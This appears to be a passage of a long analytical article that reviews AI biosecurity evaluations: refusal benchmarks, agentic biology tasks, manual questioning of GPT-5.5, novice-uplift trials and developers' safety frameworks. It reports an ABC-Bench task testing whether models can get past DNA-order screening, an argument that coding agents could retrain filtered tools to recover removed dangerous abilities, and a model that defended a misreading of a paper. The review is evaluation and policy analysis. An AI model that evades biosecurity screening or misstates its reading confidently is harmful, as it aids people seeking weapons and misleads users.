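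An average can also hide a single weak spot. For each of the four strictest models, over 40% of the dangerous prompts it answered came from the same theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

The safe prompts may also be a problem because they tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. A model could do fairly well by refusing anything long and practical, whether or not it was dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using sets of three prompts with the same framing that differ only in biological risk. BioTIER includes some detailed, practical prompts on harmless techniques, which should make the shortcut less effective, but matched prompts are a cleaner test.

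BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is correct, or whether a model would eventually comply in a longer conversation. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit on the information a model gives out when asked directly, rather than a measure of how much it would help someone. They add that a strict model offers limited protection while others are permissive, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts.

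### Results with the filters off

A refusal rate measured with the content filters off reflects only the model's training, but the public uses the model with the filters on.

A filter can account for nearly all of a model's refusals. In Marshall and colleagues' first test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of the refusals came from a filter, but in the second almost all of them did. An evaluator who ran the second test with the filter off would have missed most of what protected the product.

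Results for a released product can also go out of date quickly. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the dangerous prompts in May 2026 and 52.3% on 2 July. Grok 4.20's refusal rate fell by 12 percentage points over a similar period, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these changes as evidence that developers adjust their safeguards after release, and SecureBio now runs a public tracker of refusal rates. OpenAI could have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's filters since SecureBio measured the 66%, without changing the model.

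## Can the models carry out biological work as well as answer questions?

Research requires choosing tools, writing code, noticing mistakes and deciding what to try next, as well as knowing the right answers. SecureBio tests some of these skills with three sets of agentic tasks, ABC-Bench, ABLE and ReproBAIT, and its scientists also question models in long, open-ended conversations. Models do well on the tasks, but the results are harder to interpret than scores on knowledge tests. The conversations have revealed weaknesses in judgement that the scored tests would probably miss.

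### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench has three tasks. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a given longer sequence. In the second, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The third tests whether the model can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A program scores each result against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, which the HPCT does not.

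Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models ten times on each task in *ABC-Bench* and paid biologists to attempt the tasks without help from AI. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of work in molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. On average they scored 33% on designing DNA, 20% on programming the robot and 22% on the screening task, or about 25% overall.

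The table shows the results for the two less sensitive tasks. The scores leave out refused attempts, and an asterisk means that the model refused at least half of all attempts.

| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 76% | 57% |
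| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | 100% |
| Human experts (average) | 33% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, although some models refused the screening task and have no score on it. On the DNA design task, beating the median expert means very little, because that expert must have scored about zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and beat seven of the 12 experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and beat 11, so four experts must have scored about 75%. The remaining expert must have scored 100%, because Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score did not beat them. Those five scores are enough to produce the experts' 33% average, so the other seven must have scored about zero.

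The experts therefore either could do most of the task or submitted almost nothing that earned credit. A model could beat the median expert by getting anything right. The best models' scores are more impressive, because only one expert in 12 did as well.

The format probably explains many of the zeros. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a ready-made web tool or by hand, but the experts had to write a Python script, and several made programming errors. They also received a flat $200 per task for reasonable effort, with nothing extra for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest letting people use their usual tools in future comparisons, even if these differ from the models' tools.

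The models did best on tasks where they could draw on instructions freely available online, such as manuals for the robot's software and guides to designing DNA pieces. They scored lowest on the screening task, which had no published procedure to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can apply established methods at an expert's level but are weaker at solving new problems. This is plausible, but only the screening task tested the models on a new problem, and it could be harder for some other reason.

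SecureBio later ran ABC-Bench on GPT-5.5, which did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any of them. SecureBio found that the model had strong biological reasoning but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as indenting a script wrongly, which can stop it from running. Liu and colleagues had corrected mistakes like this in the experts' scripts before marking them. If SecureBio did not do the same for GPT-5.5, the comparison with the experts was slightly unfair to the model.

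### The robot experiment

A script that passes a software check may still fail in practice, so Liu and colleagues tried the robot task in a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model when they ran the experiment in June 2025.

A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, and a list of each container's contents. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. When the robot's software rejected a script, the assistant pasted the error message back to the model, which fixed each problem in one attempt. Once a script was free of these errors, the assistant ran it without further changes. The team did this three times, and sequencing confirmed each time that the DNA had joined correctly.

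This is good evidence that the robot task measures a real ability. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation, where it had the software to check its work but did not always do so thoroughly. In the laboratory, the assistant sent error messages back to the model until the script ran. The benchmark may therefore underestimate what a model can do with a patient user, even one who only passes on error messages.

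The experiment shows much less about whether a model could run a laboratory project. The procedure was routine, the manufacturer had written the instructions, and the DNA included a test piece that came with the kit. The assistant also prepared the robot and told the model where everything was. Nobody tried the same work without a model, so the experiment can't show how much time or skill the model saved.

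Three successes are also too few to establish that the method is reliable. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Newer models would probably make fewer errors in the script, but they would still need someone to prepare the robot.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary of the study for general readers, warns that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what an attacker would need to do. It says that the test leaves out many technical and logistical barriers, and that the results do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a bioweapon.

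### ABLE and the problem of refusals

ABLE tests whether a model can use specialised biological AI tools, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes. Its nine tasks follow a dual-use project to redesign a protein. The model plans the whole project in one task and carries out parts of it in the other eight, from finding a published structure to generating new versions of the protein and choosing the best.

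In two of the tasks, the model only has to name a suitable tool, and SecureBio checks the answer against a list. In others, it has to prepare files or run design software. SecureBio uses prediction software to judge the new proteins, so a high score doesn't show that a protein would work if someone made it.

GPT-5.5 often refused these tasks. SecureBio ran each one at least 20 times, but every attempt at the planning task included a refusal, so SecureBio could not calculate a refusal-corrected score for it. On most of the other tasks, the corrected score depended on a small share of the attempts. For example, if a model refuses 18 of 20 attempts at a pass-or-fail task, its corrected score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

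On the attempts it did not refuse, GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models, and SecureBio thought the model understood the biology and the available tools well. But SecureBio was right to call the result inconclusive, because the model might have done better or worse on the attempts it refused.

SecureBio was able to say more about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did at least as well as any other model on every ABLE task it attempted. But it refused to do the highest-level planning, which may be the best test of whether a model could direct a project. A model that does well on separate tasks may also still fail to complete the whole workflow. If it had an independent 90% chance of success at each of nine steps, it would complete all nine without a mistake only 39% of the time. An experienced user could raise those odds by noticing a bad result and repeating the step.

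ABLE has expert scores for only three of its nine tasks, so most of its results compare models only with each other. In a separate study, RAND used a set of questions and two case studies to test whether agents can choose and operate biological tools. In the case studies, agents had to navigate a tool's code, recognise what information they needed and perform basic operations. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, RAND tested seven agents and concluded that they could already manage these first steps. RAND calls the case studies "toy tasks", so they support ABLE's finding that models can use the tools, but they don't show that models can finish a difficult design.

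### ReproBAIT and rebuilding a published tool

ReproBAIT requires an agent to rebuild a biological AI tool from its scientific paper. This mainly tests whether the agent can program and train an AI model, but it matters for biosecurity because some developers limit what their tools can do by removing dangerous data before training. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this protection is weak against agents that are good at programming, because they could train the tool further and recover some of what the developer removed. An agent that can rebuild a tool from a paper has many of the skills needed to modify one.

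The score is the percentage of the original tool's published performance that the agent's version achieves. GPT-5.5 scored 82% and the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%, according to OpenAI. The safeguarded version of Sol also scored 82%, so Sol improved on GPT-5.5 only slightly or not at all.

An agent can score 82% without having done 82% of the work. Suppose a tool sorts samples into two equal groups and is right 90% of the time. A copy that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, or about 56% as often as the original. Unless the scoring corrects for this, the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first 50. Those last points may also matter most to a user, since a slightly worse tool could be adequate for one purpose and useless for another.

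In September 2026, OpenAI published SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra, which are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Astra's railfree version scored 83% on six tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% on the same tasks, though SecureBio had earlier given it 82%. SecureBio may have changed the tasks or the limits on time and computing power in between. Comparing Astra's 83% with GPT-5.5's 82% would therefore understate the improvement, which was 14 points over Sol on identical tasks.

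The average covers only six tasks, so a rise of 18 points on one tool would raise it by three points, the same as the reported gain from GPT-5.5 to the railfree GPT-5.6. Astra's gain is too large to come from a small improvement on one tool, but it could come mostly from one or two tools that Sol failed to rebuild.

Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to generate "designable" proteins within a design task's limits on time and computing power. Both the railfree version and the pre-release version that SecureBio used for its knowledge tests did so. In protein design, "designable" usually means that software predicts a protein will fold into the intended shape. This could be a more important change than a gain of a few points in an average score, but the limits make it hard to know how close earlier models had come. A model that needed slightly more time than the task allowed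 would have failed, even if a real user would have waited.

### Questioning the models by hand

Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 to find out what it knew and how willing it was to help with risky requests. Unlike a fixed test, a person can follow up on an odd answer and notice problems that the test writers didn't anticipate.

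The model's reasoning impressed the scientists. When they asked how to follow up on published research, the model proposed concrete experiments like those a postdoctoral researcher might plan. Given papers with conflicting findings, it explained how differences between the experimental systems could account for the disagreement. It also interpreted two unpublished figures more completely than GPT-5.4 did.

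GPT-5.5 also acknowledged its limits more readily than o3 had, sometimes telling the scientists that it would not guess or invent the name of a paper. But it still misread a publication and then defended the mistake. Users who have seen the model admit uncertainty several times may be more inclined to believe it when it sounds sure, and so less likely to catch a confident mistake.

It is unclear how often this happens. SecureBio's report mentions occasional misreadings in one place and a single instance in another. Even an exact count would be little help in estimating the error rate without the number of papers the scientists asked about. Human researchers misread papers too, but nobody gave a group of them the same papers for comparison.

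SecureBio's staff questioned a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol and also gave the model a long scientific task to plan and carry out. The model kept a structured record of the work and assigned parts of it to other agents. This is closer to running a project than anything in ABC-Bench, where each task is separate and has a fixed goal. However, SecureBio found that the model had important limitations in judgement, communication and decisions involving risk.

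According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio's own summary uses the milder phrase "meaningful expert uplift".

The benchmark results make this conclusion plausible. In ABC-Bench, human experts fell furthest behind the models in programming. Someone who is skilled at lab work but can't program could have the model write the code, and could often supply the judgement it lacks. A novice is in a worse position because they are less likely to notice when the model has misread a paper or chosen a poor approach.

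But no one has tested this directly. The experts in ABC-Bench worked without AI, and the manual assessment did not compare how laboratory scientists performed on a computing task with and without the model. SecureBio's conclusion about who would benefit is an informed judgement. Measuring the size of the benefit would require studies with human participants.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

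GPT-5.6 Sol's most striking results were on the knowledge tests. It scored above every human expert on all four and gained about nine points on WCB. OpenAI describes the gains on the agentic tasks as "more incremental". The scientists who questioned the model found it impressive but did not think it could work without human judgement.

Some of the difference between the models' gains on knowledge tests and on practical tasks comes from how the tests work, though the models may also be learning facts faster than they are learning to use them. Under the HPCT's strict scoring, a model that went from judging 90% of statements correctly to judging 95% could gain 20 points. The same improvement might add only five points on a test that gives partial credit. Two models already have perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, so better models can't score higher on it.

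Astra's results also go against that conclusion. Astra scored about the same as Sol on HPCT and about six points lower on WCB, but 14 points higher on ReproBAIT. A developer who ran only the knowledge tests could therefore miss a large change, although there are too few agentic tasks to prove that practical ability is now improving faster than knowledge.

The small number of tasks limits confidence in all the agentic results. ABC-Bench has three tasks, each with at most ten variations. On the robot task, GPT-5.4 scored 73%, with a standard error of 12 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, with a standard error of 14. The 22-point difference has a standard error of about 18, so it could easily be due to chance. Even many more runs wouldn't show how either model would do with a different robot or procedure.

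SecureBio chose tasks that a program could mark, which makes the results easier to reproduce but may leave out some of the most important work. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a paper about testing agents on biological data, points out that several analyses of the same data can be reasonable and that many proposed solutions need confirming in the laboratory. It suggests that the quality of an agent's decisions is often a better measure of success than whether it reaches a single correct output. SecureBio's scientists found the models weak at this kind of judgement, so tasks with one right answer may make them look more capable of independent research than they are.

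Mistakes with tools have the opposite effect. A script with one wrong indent may fail completely even if the biology behind it is sound, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The robot experiment suggests that such mistakes would rarely stop a real user, since the model fixed each one as soon as it received the error message. If evaluators recorded biological errors and tool errors separately, readers could tell which failures a person's help would likely fix.

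The manual assessments depend on the opinions of very few people. SecureBio's scientists knew which model they were questioning, and each asked about different subjects. A scientist who expects a new model to be better may judge an ambiguous answer more generously, and one who is looking for dangers may give too much weight to one alarming reply. Comparisons between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are especially uncertain because the two models' safeguards differed.

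The scientists' concrete observations deserve more weight than their overall impressions because other people can check them. Anyone with the transcript and the paper could confirm that GPT-5.5 misread the paper, but could not confirm from the phrase "impressively nuanced" that its reasoning was better than an earlier model's. SecureBio could make such judgements more reliable by asking several scientists to separately rate answers to the same questions from two models and a human specialist, without telling them who or what wrote each answer. It could then report how often the scientists agreed. This would show whether a new model's judgement had improved. SecureBio would still need open-ended conversations, which is how it found that the model would defend a false claim.

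## Do high scores mean that a model could help someone cause harm?

Even if a model knows a lot about dangerous viruses, a person who wanted to do harm would still have to get the right advice from it, act on that advice, and solve problems that written advice can't solve. Concluding from a high score that a model is dangerous therefore requires separate evidence for each of these steps.

| What has to be true | Where the evidence comes from |
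|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Knowledge tests such as the VCT, MBCT, HPCT and WCB |
| A person can ask for the answer and recognise it | Studies in which people use models on written or computer tasks |
| The person can act on the answer | Trials in a laboratory |
| The person overcomes the remaining obstacles: materials, skill, time and the risk of detection | Very few tests, and mostly expert judgement |

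Some tests don't fit into a single row. BioTIER is relevant to the second link because a person can't get an answer from a model that refuses. Agentic tests are relevant to the third because a model that can program a laboratory robot leaves less for the person to do. The fourth row has the least evidence. SecureBio's task on DNA-order screening covers one obstacle, but Ho and Berg found that existing tests only marginally address access to laboratories and equipment, if at all.

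Some writers think the danger is small because every step in making a bioweapon has to succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working, so the whole plan would succeed less than 1% of the time. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's chances would stay extremely low even if a model helped with some of the steps.

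The same arithmetic can also give reason for more concern. If a model raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of success would go from about 0.8% to about 4.6%. That is still low for any one person, but almost six times higher, which would matter if many people tried. The example also assumes only one attempt at each step. With two attempts at every step, the original plan would succeed about 13% of the time, though each repeat would take time and materials and give other people another chance to notice.

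### What a score can rule out

In mid-2025, the public tests that AI developers used most often for biological risk were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Ho and Berg rated the last two well below the VCT. LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, asks about general research tasks and was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Many of them reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's makers wanted a tool for getting models to "unlearn" hazardous facts.

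They also had reservations about the VCT. They are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, because benchmarks almost always leave out complications that people meet in real work. They think a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous.

A low score can rule danger out if a dangerous model would almost certainly do well on the test. For a high score to show that a model is dangerous, harmless models would also have to be almost certain to fail. The theory part of a driving test can only rule people out, because someone who fails it probably isn't ready to drive, but someone who passes may never have driven a car.

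Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that a model with this ability would score above the experts 95% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. A score below the experts would then reduce the chance that the model has this ability to about 3%, while a score above them would raise it only to about 28%.

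A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator got the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses half the questions or struggles with an unfamiliar harness can score low regardless of what it knows. The leading models now score too high for this kind of reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so none of those tests can rule out that it is dangerous. The tests were also never well suited to showing that a model is dangerous.

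Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of the time made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but were not strong evidence of it. They thought plausibility was enough to justify precautions. SecureBio doesn't claim much more for its own tests. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between scores and real-world risk an open question, and made answering it a main aim for 2026.

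### Can novices get the answers from a model?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested the second link with SecureBio's own questions. The researchers, mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, an AI data company, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, some with access to several mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tests over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks.

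On the HPCT, the novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while the experts had scored 31.0%. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for the experts. On the MBCT, the novices scored 25.3% with models, still below the experts' 32.5%.

The study's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be a ratio of odds, not of scores. The novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, which is between three and four times as high. That is still a large effect, and it held on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

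The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. There were also only ten participants. Some had evaluated language models before, so an ordinary beginner might ask worse questions.

The models often scored higher without the novices. On the MBCT, a model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who had models to help them, so the novices were missing correct answers that a model could have given them. Novices with models were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks, although the failed experiment would at least show that something was wrong.

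Models made no clear difference in one virology task, where novices scored 58.2% with the internet and 53.4% with models. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the task from finding information into reading it. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding the right source, so someone who already has good sources would gain less. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

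Almost 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This finding applies to models from 2025, and developers have changed their safeguards many times since.

### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on the third link is a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 novices with no more than two weeks' experience of the main methods worked alone on laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with content filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

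The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

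Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but far fewer did. The work was much harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a substantial benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like this would have found a statistically significant effect only about 36% of the time.

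The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and RNA. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with only the internet, that interval would mean between about 15% and 52% could do it with a model. The models probably helped somewhat, since the analysis put the chance of a positive effect at about 85%. The analysis also makes a fivefold effect look unlikely for these models and novices.

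Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the model group did so about six days earlier on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. People who got further in the eight weeks might have finished with a few more weeks, but the trial was too short to test this.

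### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

On a sceptical reading of this trial, test scores overstate the danger because the hard part of biology is working with one's hands. Participants in one group could use models including o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, but they did no better on the core sequence than participants without models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if beginners learn laboratory work mainly by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, participants with models lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

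The trial was also easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the DNA work. Participants also completed the parts separately and never had to combine them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that part of the challenge is moving from theory to practice, which includes knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one.

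But the details of the trial don't fit this reading very well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half the novices managed it with only the internet. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, which required identifying the correct fragments and materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

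A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models supports this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including on choices about DNA that the 2025 models had got wrong.

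Better models can remove a barrier that consists of bad advice, but they can't supply manual skill. The models' practical advice was also weaker than their VCT scores had suggested. The 2025 models beat most virologists on the VCT but still failed at practical choices that the novices depended on. A score of 43.8% was enough to beat the experts, but it meant that more than half the answers were wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell which ones.

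The new analysis can't show that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed. Correct advice about DNA would get more people past one step, but they might then fail at the next one for lack of skill. Only another trial could settle this, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection's small trial with Beam and Kimi K3 did use recent models, but its participants only wrote plans.

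The trial could have underestimated the danger in other ways too. Participants could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with access to models never showed one a picture of their work. Someone determined to cause harm might use a model more skilfully and for much longer. But using the models more did not predict success at growing cells, so extra effort alone may not have been enough.

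Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. Donoughe expects controlled uplift studies to overestimate performance in some ways and "badly underestimate it in others". GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the randomised controlled trial (RCT), also says it is not yet clear whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects. It recommends a new trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, separate from model releases because a long study can't fit into a company's release schedule. It says the main difficulty is finding people who can run the trials well, more than paying for them.

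The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that the models of that summer did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about the models people use now. A clear success in a trial would be strong evidence of danger, but a null result from a small trial can't rule danger out. Knowledge tests are roughly the reverse, as they are more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it.

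Even a clear success would leave the fourth link uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They expected risk to rise much less than laboratory skill, presumably because other obstacles would remain and few people want to cause an outbreak. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, and in a survey before the trial's results came out, forecasters had expected at least twice as many novices to finish the core sequence as actually did.

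### Novices and experienced people

Most of this research concerns novices because there are so many of them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. If a model could supply the expertise, many more of them might be able to carry one out.

A person with training starts much further along the chain. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance would be five times as high, but the gain would be only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 10 for the biologist. It would take 25 novices to add as much risk as one biologist. Which group added more risk overall would depend on how many of each would try, which no test of a model can measure.

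Experienced people may also get more from the same model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. Specialists are more likely to work faster and get help with troubleshooting than to gain new abilities, while a scientist from a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. A group can pool its members' skills, and someone who already works in a laboratory may be able to get around checks that would stop an outsider.

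These expectations are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger average gain for biologists than for students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the task was a written one. In 2026, Anthropic also tested biologists with doctorates on written plans, and reported that models improved the plans, but not enough to make even the best of them fully workable. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some training can put a model's advice into practice, but it doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

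Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial that compares experienced biologists with and without a model. Such a trial would be harder to run than the one with novices. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit for eight weeks, and they would do well on routine tasks with or without help. A task difficult enough to show a benefit might be dangerous or produce knowledge that nobody should publish. GovAI expects trials for many of the most serious threats to be substantially harder to design, and recommends piloting studies of experts now.

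A pilot study could recruit biologists from one field to do unfamiliar but harmless work in another, to test whether a model can fill the gaps in a trained person's knowledge. Chan and colleagues want future studies to measure separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure, and to report the results for each kind of user. Novices and experts may differ most in how well they recover from failure. Participants in the 2025 trial could repeat a task as often as they liked, but repeating a task only helps someone who can work out what went wrong.

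## What part do outside results play in release decisions?

The largest developers use a safety framework to decide whether to release a model. This written policy sorts models into capability levels and ties each level to safeguards. Outside organisations write some of the tests, run others, and try to get around the safeguards. Developers have fixed weaknesses that outsiders found in their safeguards, but none appears to have said publicly that an outside biology result changed a model's level or delayed its release.

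### From test scores to safeguards

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treats a model as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known, severe threats. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering work without human intervention.

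Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company makes the decision.

To decide a model's capability level, OpenAI gives each of its biology tests an indicative threshold. The four thresholds for High capability are based on human scientists' scores. Three are the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the score of a group's most common answers. These groups are small. On TroubleshootingBench, which 12 scientists took, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so 12 different scientists could have moved the threshold by several points. The tests of Critical capability have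 no human scores, so OpenAI relied on its own judgement and advice from outside experts to set those thresholds.

Anthropic uses the level CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of one of the company's system cards, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to create a new weapon.

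Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1. Its safeguards included real-time filters, controls on who could be exempt from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. A company can also give different customers different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks. A worrying test result may therefore lead a company to restrict who gets a capability without delaying the release.

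### How GPT-5.6 came to be "High"

OpenAI ran seven biology tests on the GPT-5.6 family, which consists of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. For each test, the table shows the family's highest score if OpenAI states it in the text.

| Test | Level | Score | Indicative threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | High | 55.5% (Sol) | 31% | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-answer version | High | 43.5% (Sol) | 54% | No |
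| Tacit knowledge, with refusals counted as correct | High | 84.1% (Terra) | 80% | Yes |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 48.0% (Sol) | 36.4% | Yes |
| Predicting how well altered gene-therapy viruses package | Critical | 0.529 (Sol) | 0.600 | No |
| Finding the protein that binds to a target | Critical | Below threshold | 30% | No |
| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins | Critical | Below threshold | Beats existing software 90% of the time | No |

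Scores on three of the four High tests were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the whole family as High. It called this a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. If it had required all four, the models would have fallen short on ProtocolQA, where Sol needed about a dozen more correct answers out of 108.

OpenAI was right not to insist on all four tests before treating the model as High. Wrongly treating a model as High means unnecessary refusals for some scientists, but wrongly treating it as less than High may give the public a dangerous model without the right safeguards. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many tests would have been enough, so readers can't tell whether two out of four would also have led to High, or whether the company would have weighed the tests differently.

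OpenAI thinks two of the three tests the models passed, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, may be saturated, partly because GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher on both. It doesn't express this doubt about the third test, on virology. The clearest test result in favour of High therefore came from questions that SecureBio wrote, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

No model reached the threshold on any of the three Critical tests, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any of the models as Critical. The best documented test uses data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives results for 5,000 altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy and predicts the results for another 1,000. The score measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Sol scored 0.529, GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, and a simple method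 based on a freely available protein model scored 0.288.

The other two tests, which OpenAI is retiring, are weaker evidence. On the protein-binding test, guessing at random among the five candidates would be right 20% of the time, so the threshold is only ten percentage points above chance. The accidental clue in the test's software could only have raised scores, which makes a result below the threshold somewhat more reassuring. On the DNA test, errors by the AI models that marked the designs could have made Sol look better or worse than it was.

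### Where SecureBio's own findings appear

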